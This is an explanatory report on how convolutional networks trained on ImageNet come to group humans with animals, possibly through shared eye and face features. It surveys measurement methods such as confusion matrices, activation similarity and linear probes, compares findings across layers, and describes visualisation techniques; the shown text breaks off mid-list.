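# Shared visual features behind category grouping in convolutional networks: faces, eyes, humans and animals

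## Convolutional networks, features and category groups

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that recognises images by passing them through successive layers of small pattern detectors, which are learned from labelled photographs. Through most of the 2010s, such networks were the standard tool of computer vision, and researchers usually trained them to give each picture one narrow label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". The labels don't indicate which categories resemble each other, but a trained network still treats some as more alike than others. The best-studied example is people and animals, whose pictures tend to produce similar activity inside a network, while pictures of vehicles or tools tend to produce different activity. People and animals both have eyes, heads and faces, so a natural explanation is that the network has learned detectors for these parts that respond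 to both.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the value under it and adds up the products. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, call this a dot product and say that a non-linear step may follow it. That step commonly replaces negative sums with zero. The network repeats the calculation with the filter at each remaining position. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large number where a bright wall is just to the left of the dog's dark ear, and roughly zero in the middle of the wall.

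The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, and a layer has as many maps as filters. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the usual next step, pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a map. Pooling shrinks the map and reduces the effect of moving the dog slightly to the left. The next layer's filters run over the stack of maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of edges, and the layer after that responds to combinations of those combinations. A single number deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the photograph. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the early layers learn to detect edges and simple textures, later ones more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers objects or parts of objects. For the dog, one late map might have its high values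 over the snout and another over the fur.

What remains is to turn the maps into an answer. In the design that *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes, the network averages each map of the last convolutional layer over all its positions, which leaves one number per map, and then takes a weighted sum of these averages for each class. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives the score of class *m* as

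$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{f=1}^{F} w_{m,f}\, a_f$$

where the sum runs over all *F* maps, $a_f$ is the average of map *f*, and $w_{m,f}$ is the weight that connects map *f* to class *m*. If one map responds to floppy ears, its weight for "beagle" is probably large and its weight for "fire engine" close to zero or negative. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Some older designs replace the averaging with fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes in all the outputs of the layer before, but they too end in a weighted sum. In either case each class has its own weights, while all the classes draw on the same set of activations. A detector that helps with beagles is thus available to every other class as well.

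The network learns its filters from labeled photographs rather than having engineers write them. Its weights start out random. For each training photograph, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and backpropagation calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce that error. If an eye detector develops, it does so because it lowered the error on the training labels.

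In this report, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer (one filter and its output map) or one neuron of a fully connected layer. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image or a given place in it. A feature is a visual pattern that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. Units and features do not correspond one to one. *Learned Features* reports that VGG, a widely studied family of convolutional networks, has 95 channels that count as dog detectors under one common test, and that 193 of the 512 channels in one of its late layers match no concept the testers had labeled.

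Category grouping is a network's tendency to represent some categories as more alike than others, or to confuse them with each other more often. Researchers measure it from the network's activations or its mistakes. A superordinate category is a broad category that contains narrower ones, as "animal" contains "beagle".

### The labels in ImageNet, and the one that is missing

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this part has 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one label, in 1,000 classes of 732 to 1,300 photographs. The organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no class is an ancestor of another. Since "beagle" is on the list,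 "dog" and "animal" cannot be. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could make fine distinctions, and the list has had 120 breeds since then.

Animals in general make up a large share of the classes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are extinct (the trilobite and the triceratops). These classes are spread unevenly across kinds of animal. *L-WISE* (2024) sorted them into everyday groups for an experiment with human participants, and put 118 classes under "dog", 14 under "monkey" and five under "house cat".

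Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, find only three classes of person in ImageNet's classification list: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The list has no class for a person in general, a face or a body. The ImageNet contest's separate detection task, in which an algorithm has to find every object in a scene, has 200 broader classes, including "person" and "dog".

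These omissions make the human-animal case informative. If the training labels had been "animal" and "vehicle", a network that grouped animals together would only be doing what it was trained to do. With the 1,000 narrow classes, the usual loss function depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the labels don't indicate that a beagle is closer to a husky than to a teapot. The labels provide even less information about people, because most photographs of people have no fitting label at all. If a network places people near animals, the cause must be how the photographs look or how the network processes them.

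The presence of people and animals in the same photographs does not easily explain why networks group them together, because faces are far more common in images of some objects than in images of birds or insects. Yang and colleagues marked 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of those they examined. Faces appear in 58.9% of the images in clothing classes, 47.6% of those in musical-instrument classes and 35.3% of those in wheeled-vehicle classes, against 1.7% for birds and 1.8% for insects. Luccioni and Rolnick, who had experts check the validation images of wild animals, found humans in 6.7% of them. If appearing together determined the grouping, networks should group people more closely with musical instruments than with birds. Dogs could be an exception, since owners like to be photographed with them, but neither set of figures includes a separate rate for pets.

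A side result of the face-marking exercise points to appearance instead. Yang and colleagues used a commercial face detector from Amazon and then had people correct its output. On 500 validation images from ten randomly chosen mammal classes, the detector raised 104 false alarms, including 32 on the 50 gorilla images and 20 on the 50 images of Bernese mountain dogs. Most were animal faces that it had mistaken for human ones. The detector was built for a different task than an ImageNet classifier, so this is only a hint about the networks at issue, but it suggests that human and animal faces share visual features that a detector can pick up.

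### Presence, sharing and dependence

Showing that eyes explain why a network groups people with animals requires answering three separate questions: whether the network has a feature for eyes, whether both people and animals activate it, and whether the grouping depends on it. Finding a unit that responds strongly to eyes is not enough to answer all three.

A feature's presence is the easiest thing to establish. A researcher can examine what drives a unit, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (2019) describes a linear classifier trained to separate animate from inanimate using the final layer of VGG-16. The network was shown 960 pictures, half of them of animals or parts of animals. A successful probe proves that the information is available, but it proves little about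 what the network does with it, because the probe's weights are learned separately from the network's. This particular test is also fairly easy to pass. The final layer holds one score for each ImageNet class, 398 of which are animals, so a classifier could do well by adding up the animal scores.

Identifying a shared feature requires comparing a unit's responses across categories. A snout detector might respond to dogs and bears but not to people, so it would not help group people with dogs. An eye detector might respond to all three. Even a unit that is active for both people and dogs may be responding to something else in the images, such as lawns. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose most strongly activating images all show a dog with a tennis ball. The images alone don't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both.

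Only an intervention can test whether the grouping of people and animals depends on a shared feature such as eyes. A researcher can cover the eyes in the pictures, or silence the units that respond to eyes, and check whether people and animals are still close together. They may well be, because limbs, rounded outlines, or the textures of skin and fur could be enough to keep them grouped, and a network with 95 dog channels has plenty of other channels that could compensate for the loss. The two categories can therefore share a feature without their grouping depending on it.

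Faces are common in ImageNet, but networks hardly depend on them to recognize its classes, as Yang and colleagues showed in a face-blurring experiment. They trained 15 network designs on ImageNet with all the marked faces blurred, tested them on equally blurred images, and compared the results with ordinary training. Their main measure, top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest scores), fell by 0.4 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people wear or hold against the face, by 8.7 points for "mask" and 8.9 for "harmonica".

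This result does not prove that faces are irrelevant to the human-animal grouping. The blurring covered human faces but not dogs' faces, apart from a few marked in error. The networks were also trained on the blurred images from the start, so they could learn to use other features instead. Finally, the experiment measured accuracy on the 1,000 labels, which can stay the same while the distances between categories change. Testing whether the grouping depends on faces would require measuring the grouping itself.

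### Why the evidence still comes from convolutional networks

The main successor to convolutional networks is the vision transformer, which dates from the end of 2020. It cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let every patch draw on information from every other. According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two.

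The difference between convolutional networks and transformers matters less than this history might suggest. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) notes that modern convolutional designs, with larger filters and updated training methods, closed much of the gap with transformers. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an improved transformer on the 1,000-class ImageNet alone. Its largest listed version reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-L at the same image size.

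In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected each of 70 image models to three language models and ranked the 210 combinations. Transformers trained on images paired with text took the top places. The best combination using the only ConvNeXt ranked 65th, but that model was fairly small and had been trained to copy other models, so its rank is a poor guide to what convolution can do.

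Learning from text is a drawback when studying why people and animals are grouped together. Captions frequently mention both, often with the same verbs, so a model trained on them could pick up the grouping from language. A network trained on a closed list of 1,000 labels, with no general label for a person, can't learn it that way. Convolutional units are also partly easier to interpret because each responds to a limited area of fixed size, so a high value in a feature map corresponds to a place in the photograph. Many of the methods for studying units were developed for these networks, and *Learned Features* notes that the literature on visualising features concentrates on them. Convolutional networks are also still used in research. *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) calls one of them, ResNet50, "maybe most common" of the architectures it examines.

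Neuroscientists also have reasons to study convolutional networks. The networks' design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which Kunihiko Fukushima used as the basis for a working model, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Lindsay reviews studies in which the activations of trained convolutional networks predict the responses of neurons in the visual systems of monkeys and humans better than earlier models did, with later layers matching higher visual areas. Researchers can also retrain such a network on different pictures, or change its architecture, and see how this affects the match. Much of the work on animals, faces and category grouping in these networks comes from laboratories whose main interest is the brain.

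## How the grouping of humans and animals is measured

Researchers measure category grouping in three main ways, and the result depends partly on which one they use. They count how often a network mistakes one class for another, compare the activations that different pictures produce, or train a linear probe to separate animals from everything else.

### Counting mistakes

A confusion matrix is a table with one row and one column for every class. A researcher runs labelled test images through the network and, for each image, adds 1 to the cell where the row of the correct class meets the column of the network's answer. Correct answers fall on the diagonal. If the network mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, the count goes up in the beagle row, under "basset hound". The mistakes look scattered when the classes are in alphabetical order, so the researcher reorders the rows and columns in the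 same way to put classes the network often confuses next to each other. If most confusions happen within groups, the mistakes then form square blocks along the diagonal.

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) did this for publicly available networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It consistently found two large blocks that together contained more than 98% of the mistakes. One block held natural objects, such as animals and plants, and the other held artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks had 400 and 600 classes and the mistakes were spread at random, about 52% would fall inside them. Smaller blocks within these two held most of the mistakes.

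Alsallakh and colleagues also sorted the classes by their place in the WordNet hierarchy, which was not used to train the networks, and saw the same groups. This second ordering matters because a sorting procedure designed to find blocks will tend to find some.

The two blocks form very early in training, so the network separates natural objects from artefacts long before it can name most of them. Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the network design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and drew the matrix after each epoch (one pass through all the training images). An untrained network answers at random, so its mistakes are spread evenly. Both blocks were visible after one epoch. Smaller groups emerged in the second, and by the end of training most of the remaining mistakes were within narrow groups. For example, AlexNet could tell dogs from other things but often confused one breed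 with another.

Researchers can also use the same matrix to score a whole group. For the group "dog", a beagle labelled "basset hound" counts as correct. Group-level recall is the share of dog pictures that receive any dog label, and group-level precision is the share of pictures with a dog label that show dogs. Alsallakh and colleagues used precision to test how well the network GoogLeNet groups images without colour. On grey versions of the validation images, precision fell by 60% for fruits, 43% for vegetables and 67% for dishes, and the network confused food with tableware, fungi and fishes. The network evidently relies heavily on colour to group foods. The human-animal case requires a similar test that removes eyes or faces instead of colour.

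Confusion matrices have a serious drawback for measuring how networks group humans with animals, though. ImageNet's classification list has no general class for people, so the two blocks are evidence of how networks group animals but provide little evidence about how they group people. The natural block also contains plants, which have no eyes or heads, so networks must group a daisy with a dog by other features, perhaps outdoor backgrounds or irregular outlines.

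### Comparing activations

Comparing activations avoids the problem of missing labels, because any picture produces activations, even if the network has no class for what it shows. As an invented example, suppose a network has three channels, which respond to eye-like patterns, fur and metal edges. Their average activations, in that order, are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for pictures of people, (0.9, 0.7, 0) for dogs and (0.1, 0, 0.9) for cars.

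A common measure of how alike two such lists are is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists channel by channel and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, so the result depends only on the pattern of activation, not its overall strength. If no activation is negative, the result lies between 0 (no channel in common) and 1 (the same pattern). For the person and the dog, the products are 0.72, 0.07 and 0, which add up to 0.79. Dividing by both lengths, 0.812 and 1.140, gives 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the person and the car. By this measure, the toy network groups people with dogs, and the eye-like channel contributes 0.72 of the 0.79.

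Setting the eye-like channel to zero for all three changes the person to (0, 0.1, 0.1), the dog to (0, 0.7, 0) and the car to (0, 0, 0.9). The person's similarity to the dog and to the car is now 0.71 in both cases, so the grouping has disappeared. Most of the change comes from the car, since the person's similarity to the dog falls only from 0.85 to 0.71 while the similarity to the car triples. The person now has only small, equal values for fur and metal, and cosine similarity ignores how small they are.

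Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, leads to a different conclusion. It does take strength into account, and smaller values mean greater similarity.

| | All three channels | Eye-like channel at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, person and dog | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity, person and car | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Euclidean distance, person and dog | 0.62 | 0.61 |
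| Euclidean distance, person and car | 1.07 | 0.81 |

After the change, the person is still closer to the dog than to the car by Euclidean distance. The researcher's choice of measure therefore partly determines whether the grouping "depends on" the eye-like channel. Researchers who silence units in real networks face the same choice.

With real images, the researcher repeats the comparison for every pair and enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix, often as 1 minus the similarity. A set of 240 images has 28,680 different pairs. The researcher can then average the values within and between categories, or compare the whole matrix with one made from brain recordings.

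Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, made this kind of comparison with 240 images. In their main experiments, on monkeys, they found that neurons that normally respond to faces also respond to the place above a body where a face ought to be. To test whether training alone could link faces with bodies, they gave an ImageNet-trained AlexNet pictures of human faces, headless human bodies, animals, houses, handheld tools and other objects. At each layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations for each pair of images.

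Human faces remained distinct from animals, houses, tools and other objects in every layer. In the two deepest layers compared, however, faces overlapped with headless bodies. In the deeper of the two, a face and a body were almost as similar as two bodies. Untrained copies of AlexNet did not show this overlap.

This result is some evidence against the idea that eye-like features lead networks to group people with animals. Headless bodies ended up near the faces and animals did not, although most animals have eyes. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that faces and bodies overlap because they occur together in the training photographs, and so carry similar information about the correct label. This explanation would work poorly for people and animals, since human faces are rare in ImageNet's pictures of birds and insects. But shared features would be hard to detect in this comparison, because a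 picture filled by a human face also differs from a picture of an animal in scale and outline, and an eye-like feature in both might account for only a small part of the total activation.

### Training a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above a threshold, the probe classifies the input as "animal". In the toy network, weights of +1 for the eye-like channel, +1 for fur and −1 for metal edges, with a threshold of zero, give the dog a score of 1.6, the person 0.8 and the car −0.8. The probe therefore classifies both the dog and the person as animals, the person by a smaller margin. Without the eye-like channel, the person's score drops to exactly 0, the threshold, while the dog and the car remain on opposite sides of it.

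Training a new probe after removing the channel could give a different result. With a weight of 2 for fur, the person would score 0.1 and be back on the animal side. A new probe tests whether any information about the distinction is left, whereas a fixed probe tests only whether one way of reading the activations still works.

The distance from the boundary gives every image a degree instead of a yes or no. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* uses it to score how animal-like a picture looks. The probe on the final layer of VGG-16, described in section 1, correctly sorted 92.2% of pictures left out of its training. The researchers then applied the probe to four new pictures of each of 40 animals and used each picture's distance from the boundary as its score.

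To test these scores, the researchers compared them with human perception. Participants saw 16 pictures, 15 of which showed the same object in different sizes, and had to find the odd one out. People take longer when the odd picture resembles the rest, so reaction times measure visual similarity. The researchers trained a second animal/non-animal classifier on those times and compared its ranking of 12 of the animals with the network's. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.64, so pictures that the network's probe scores as more animal-like also tend to look more animal-like to people.

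The network's scores were less closely related to brain activity. The researchers also recorded activity in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects, and ranked pictures by how animal-like the activity was. People ranked as the most animal-like, while reptiles and insects fell on the inanimate side on average. This ranking correlated with the network's scores at only 0.16, compared with 0.30 for ratings of how much each animal can think and feel. The brain's ordering may therefore depend on something besides visual likeness, although the ratings are not fully separate from visual likeness either. When the researchers trained a model to predict such ratings from the activations of VGG-16's final layer, its predictions for the 12 animals correlated with the real ratings at 0.61.

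A probe of this kind can also be run on a picture of a person. If the picture scores on the animal side, that would be good evidence that the network groups people with animals, but only if the animal pictures used to train the probe contained no people. Otherwise, the probe might have learned a separate cue for people and added it to its cues for animals.

### Units that respond to a whole group

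The toy network has a channel that obviously serves both people and dogs. In a real network, a researcher has to search for such units, and Alsallakh and colleagues devised a score for this. For a unit *N* and a group of classes *G*, it is

$$R_G(N) = \frac{Q_{1/4}\big(\{f_N(x) : x \in G\}\big)}{Q_{3/4}\big(\{f_N(x) : x \notin G\}\big)}$$

Here $f_N(x)$ is the unit's total response to image *x*, summed over all positions. The numerator is the response that three quarters of the group's images exceed, and the denominator is the response that three quarters of all other images stay below. If those values are 6 and 2, the score is 3. A high score requires the unit to respond to nearly the whole group, so a unit that responds strongly to a few buses but ignores other vehicles would score low on "wheeled vehicle".

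Using this score on GoogLeNet, Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit in an early layer that responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but several in a later one. Such group-level units often responded to shape, pose or background. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background helped to identify fishes and geological formations. Colour and some textures were shared across groups. No unit responded clearly more to "devices" than to everything else, probably because devices look too different from one another.

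Some of the units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. The formula allows this because the denominator stays low as long as fewer than a quarter of the images outside the group excite the unit. Alsallakh and colleagues say these units detect a pose that both groups share. A car and a cow seen from the side both have a long body with supports underneath, and the units may be responding to that shape.

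Mammals and vehicles share features such as these pose units, but they fall in different blocks of the confusion matrix, and the network rarely confuses them. Grouping depends on the balance between all the features two categories share and all those that separate them, so finding some shared features between humans and animals is not enough to show that a network groups them together.

The score also measures one unit at a time, so it may miss a lot. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) represented concepts by combinations of units. They found that most concepts require several units and that a single unit often helps encode several concepts. An eye-like feature could therefore be spread over many units, none of which would stand out in a search for "people and animals".

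### At which layers the groups appear

If people and animals share features such as eyes, their grouping should be strongest in the layers that detect parts of objects, and perhaps weaker near the output, where the network must separate the classes. The evidence comes from different networks and methods and is only partly consistent.

Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict all the classes, then scored whether each prediction fell in the right group. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output did, and only the narrow distinctions needed the deeper layers. This fits their observation that the early units settle within the first two epochs, when the two big blocks appear.

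In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) trained probes on individual layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 to distinguish animal from non-animal images. Accuracy rose more steadily with depth here, almost linearly from the first layers to the last, and reached 95.0% at the top of VGG16. Retraining VGG16 on the animal task added only two percentage points.

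The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Eberhardt and colleagues made the task harder for early layers by turning all the pictures grey and discarding those of objects on white backgrounds. They also gave each probe at most 4,096 randomly chosen activations from a convolutional layer. The first layer of VGG16 produces about 3.2 million activations per image, so its probe received roughly 0.1% of them.

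Eberhardt and colleagues also compared the probes with people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and had half a second to respond. The participants were right 77.4% of the time, less often than the probes on the best layers. The probes' confidence on individual pictures matched human performance best at about 70% of the network's depth, and the match declined after that. The top layers of VGG16 did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, while people did better on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera. This suggests that the top layers depend less on a clear frontal face than people do, though the evidence is only a few example pictures. The researchers had removed all images containing humans, so the experiment is only about animals.

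*The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* calculated the animal-likeness of the 40 animals from each layer of VGG-16. Scores from the middle layers were similar to one another, as were scores from the late layers, but the two sets had little in common. Middle and late layers can therefore both separate animals from objects while using different features, which is another reason to treat them separately.

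The best evidence for a role of eyes and heads comes from *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2018). Three people watched hours of video in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the response at each point of the visual cortex from the activations of the 50-layer ResNet. They then ran 64,000 pictures from 80 categories through the network and the model, averaged the predicted responses for each category, and compared every pair of categories. The categories formed three clusters: living things (people, animals and plants), non-living objects, and scenes.

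To find out which layers produced the clusters, Wen and colleagues repeated the prediction with all layers but one set to zero. The first layer produced no clusters. At layer 4, non-living objects separated from the rest, and all three clusters were present from layers 10 to 19 onwards. They were clearest at layer 31, according to an index that is high when categories resemble others in their own cluster more than those outside it. The researchers then made pictures of what some units in that layer respond to (see the next section). The 18 examples they show include shapes and patterns, parts of houses and mountains, and parts of animals and faces such as heads and eyes.

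This makes eye-like and head-like features only plausible contributors to the cluster of living things. Wen and colleagues did not remove the eye and head units to test whether the cluster depends on them, and plants belong to the same cluster despite having neither eyes nor heads. The clusters are also based on predicted brain responses. The fitted model gives more weight to ResNet features that help predict human brain responses, and some brain regions respond strongly to both people and animals. The same features could be less prominent in ResNet's own activations.

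Malakhova (2020), in *Information representation space in artificial and biological neural networks*, found that at the last stages of processing a category has its own set of features, with little or no overlap with other categories. This seems to limit the sharing of features between categories to the middle of the network. Her dissertation (2025), *Исследование и интерпретация при помощи искусственных нейронных сетей механизмов описания зрительных образов*, describes an analysis of this kind in detail, with very similar figures. She took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in every layer of VGG16, and compared the resulting tables with an ideal one in which images of the same class have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. The correlation with this ideal was 0.04 in the first layer, 0.34 in the last convolutional layer and 0.74 in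 the output layer.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this trend. It reports that minimising the usual loss function amounts to maximising the information about the categories in the activations just before the decision. When the categories are 1,000 narrow classes, training should therefore favour late layers that distinguish beagles from huskies. *Why Latent Representations in Convolutional Neural Networks Fall Outside Visual Space* (Malakhova, 2018) reports an extreme case, in which some members of a category strongly activate a unit while others that look similar inhibit it.

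But classes can be easy to tell apart and still be grouped. Malakhova's ideal table treats two breeds of terrier as being as different as a dog and an aeroplane, so a correlation of 0.74 with it leaves room for related classes to be closer than unrelated ones. In her data they are closer, at least in the last convolutional layer. The average similarity between Norwich terriers and Australian terriers rose from 0.12 in the first layer to 0.36 in the last, and that between two other dog breeds, the schipperke and the groenendael, rose from 0.09 to 0.37. Both final values are about twice the average similarity between two images of the same class in that layer, which was 0.18. Malakhova chose these pairs because they were among the most similar, so they do not indicate how common the effect is.

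The similarity between unrelated classes can instead fall in later layers. Pictures of echidnas and apiaries had a similarity of 0.26 in the first layer and 0.52 in the third, presumably because both have a lot of fine, busy texture. From the tenth layer on, it was 0.02 or less. The later convolutional layers of VGG16 apparently discard this kind of accidental resemblance while strengthening the resemblance between related animals.

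Two further findings are hard to reconcile with separate features for each category. According to the summary of Malakhova's dissertation (2025), a category changed the activity of 57% to 70% of a layer's units on images the network had not seen in training. Two categories that each affect at least 57% of a layer's units must both affect at least 14% of them, although the effects could be in opposite directions. In the confusion matrix, which records the network's final answers, more than 98% of mistakes stay within the same block, which would not happen if related classes no longer had anything in common by that stage.

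For animals, then, sharing continues well past the middle layers, but this may not be true for people. When Wen and colleagues looked only at the brain areas that respond to living things, the predicted responses split into land animals, aquatic animals, plants and humans. This split was sharpest at the very top of ResNet, while living things grouped together most clearly 19 layers lower. If ResNet's own activations follow the same pattern, the features that people share with animals have most of their effect in the middle of the network, and the last layers increasingly separate people from animals again.

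## Finding what a unit responds to by visualisation

Wen and colleagues saw the heads and eyes in layer 31 of ResNet by using visualisation, a family of methods that turn a unit's behaviour into a picture. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain one unit or one class at a time. Finding which features people share with animals requires comparing two categories, and some of the methods suit that much better than others.

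### The images that excite a unit most

The simplest method needs only a trained network, a unit and a large set of photographs. The researcher runs every photograph through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation and looks at the top few. In a convolutional layer, the position of the highest value in the unit's feature map also shows which patch of the photograph to crop. The result is a small set of patches, often nine, and the researcher has to guess what they have in common.

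In easy cases, people are good at judging what a unit responds to from example photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants photographs that strongly activate a unit of GoogLeNet and others that barely activate it. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activates the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

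However, the new photographs were also extreme cases. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people a similar task for 767 units from nine networks, and the average score was about 80% for every network. When they repeated the task for two of the networks with new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, scores dropped sharply. A gallery of top images therefore gives people a fairly poor idea of how a unit responds to other images. None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

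Looking only at a unit's strongest images is a serious problem in the search for shared features, because it can hide weaker responses to other categories. Suppose the nine strongest images for a unit are all dogs' faces. The unit may respond to human faces at 70% of that strength, and the gallery would still contain no people. This outcome is likely with ImageNet, which has many more classes of dog than of person, giving dogs far more chances to reach the top nine. It's safer to make a separate gallery for each category and to compare the activations as well as the pictures.

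### Tracing a response back to the pixels

A unit's top images can also have several things in common, or apparently nothing. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows a unit whose top images have foreground objects with little resemblance to one another. When Zeiler and Fergus traced the unit's activation back to the pixels that caused it, they found that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

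Their method, deconvolution, takes one photograph and one activation as input. The researcher sets all other activations in that layer to zero and runs the network's operations backwards, layer by layer. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so the forward pass records where each of those values was, and the backward pass puts the signal back there. The backward pass then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. The output is an image that looks like a fragment of the original photograph, in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. For one unit in the fourth layer, these were the eyes and noses of dogs.

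Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient instead. For a class score $S_c$ and a photograph $I_0$, they calculated

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

which gives, for every pixel and colour, how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. Taking the largest absolute value over the three colours gives one number per pixel, and the result is a saliency map. Backpropagation calculates it in a single pass.

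Simonyan and colleagues also proved that deconvolution and the gradient are nearly the same calculation. They differ only at the step that replaces negative values with zero. The gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the network's own value was negative on the way up, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the backward signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a third variant, guided backpropagation, which applies both rules. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the treatment of this step as one of the main differences within the whole family of methods. With invented numbers for three positions in a layer, the rules work as follows:

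| Value on the way up | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Guided backpropagation gives the cleanest pictures because it discards the most, including all evidence against the class. It also tends to highlight anything with clear edges, whether or not those edges help to tell one class from another. Guided Grad-CAM corrects for this by using a coarse heat map of where the evidence for the class lies. To make the heat map, Grad-CAM calculates how much each feature map in the last convolutional layer raises the class score, multiplies the feature map by that amount and adds up the results. Guided Grad-CAM then enlarges the heat map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation image, which leaves only the fine details in the areas the heat map highlights.

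### Synthesising an image

Activation maximisation does not need a photograph. It searches for the image that activates a unit most, and its output is meant to show the unit's preferred feature without the accidental company that features keep in photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(\Phi(x) - R(x)\big)$$

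where $\Phi(x)$ is the unit's activation for image *x* and $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates the gradient of the whole expression with respect to each pixel, changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats. This is the same backpropagation as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

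The penalty is necessary because many images that strongly activate a unit look like noise to people. Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues discouraged large differences between neighbouring pixels and shifted the image slightly between steps. The resulting image therefore depends partly on the researcher's assumptions about what natural images look like.

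The synthetic image also depends on how the search proceeds. When the unit responds to ostriches, each step can make an existing ostrich head more vivid or add another elsewhere, and both increase the activation. Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier methods therefore tended to fill the image with repeated fragments, such as ostrich heads without bodies or eyes without faces. They reduced the repetition by changing the pixels near the centre more than those at the edge. A synthetic image full of eyes is some evidence that the unit responds to eyes, but we can infer very little from the number of eyes.

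The best-known case is DeepDream, a program Google engineers released in 2015. It starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a layer already responds to, and its pictures became famous for the eyes and dogs' faces that spread over clouds and trees. The usual explanation is that the training data, ImageNet, has so many dog breeds that a network trained on it needs many units for parts of dogs. A patch of cloud that faintly resembles a muzzle activates those units, and the program amplifies their response. Eyes are visible in most of ImageNet's animal classes, and the program's tendency to repeat fragments multiplies them. A network trained on other pictures should produce different objects. The dogs and eyes are thus better evidence of what ImageNet contains than of what a network relies on when it groups people with animals.

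A further weakness is that a search that produces one image may mix several kinds of picture that drive the same unit. A unit for bell peppers has to respond to red ones and green ones, whole or cut open. Nguyen and colleagues' multifaceted visualisation makes a separate image for each kind:

1. Collect the images that belong to the unit. For an output unit these are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class, and for a hidden unit the 1,000 validation images that activate it most.
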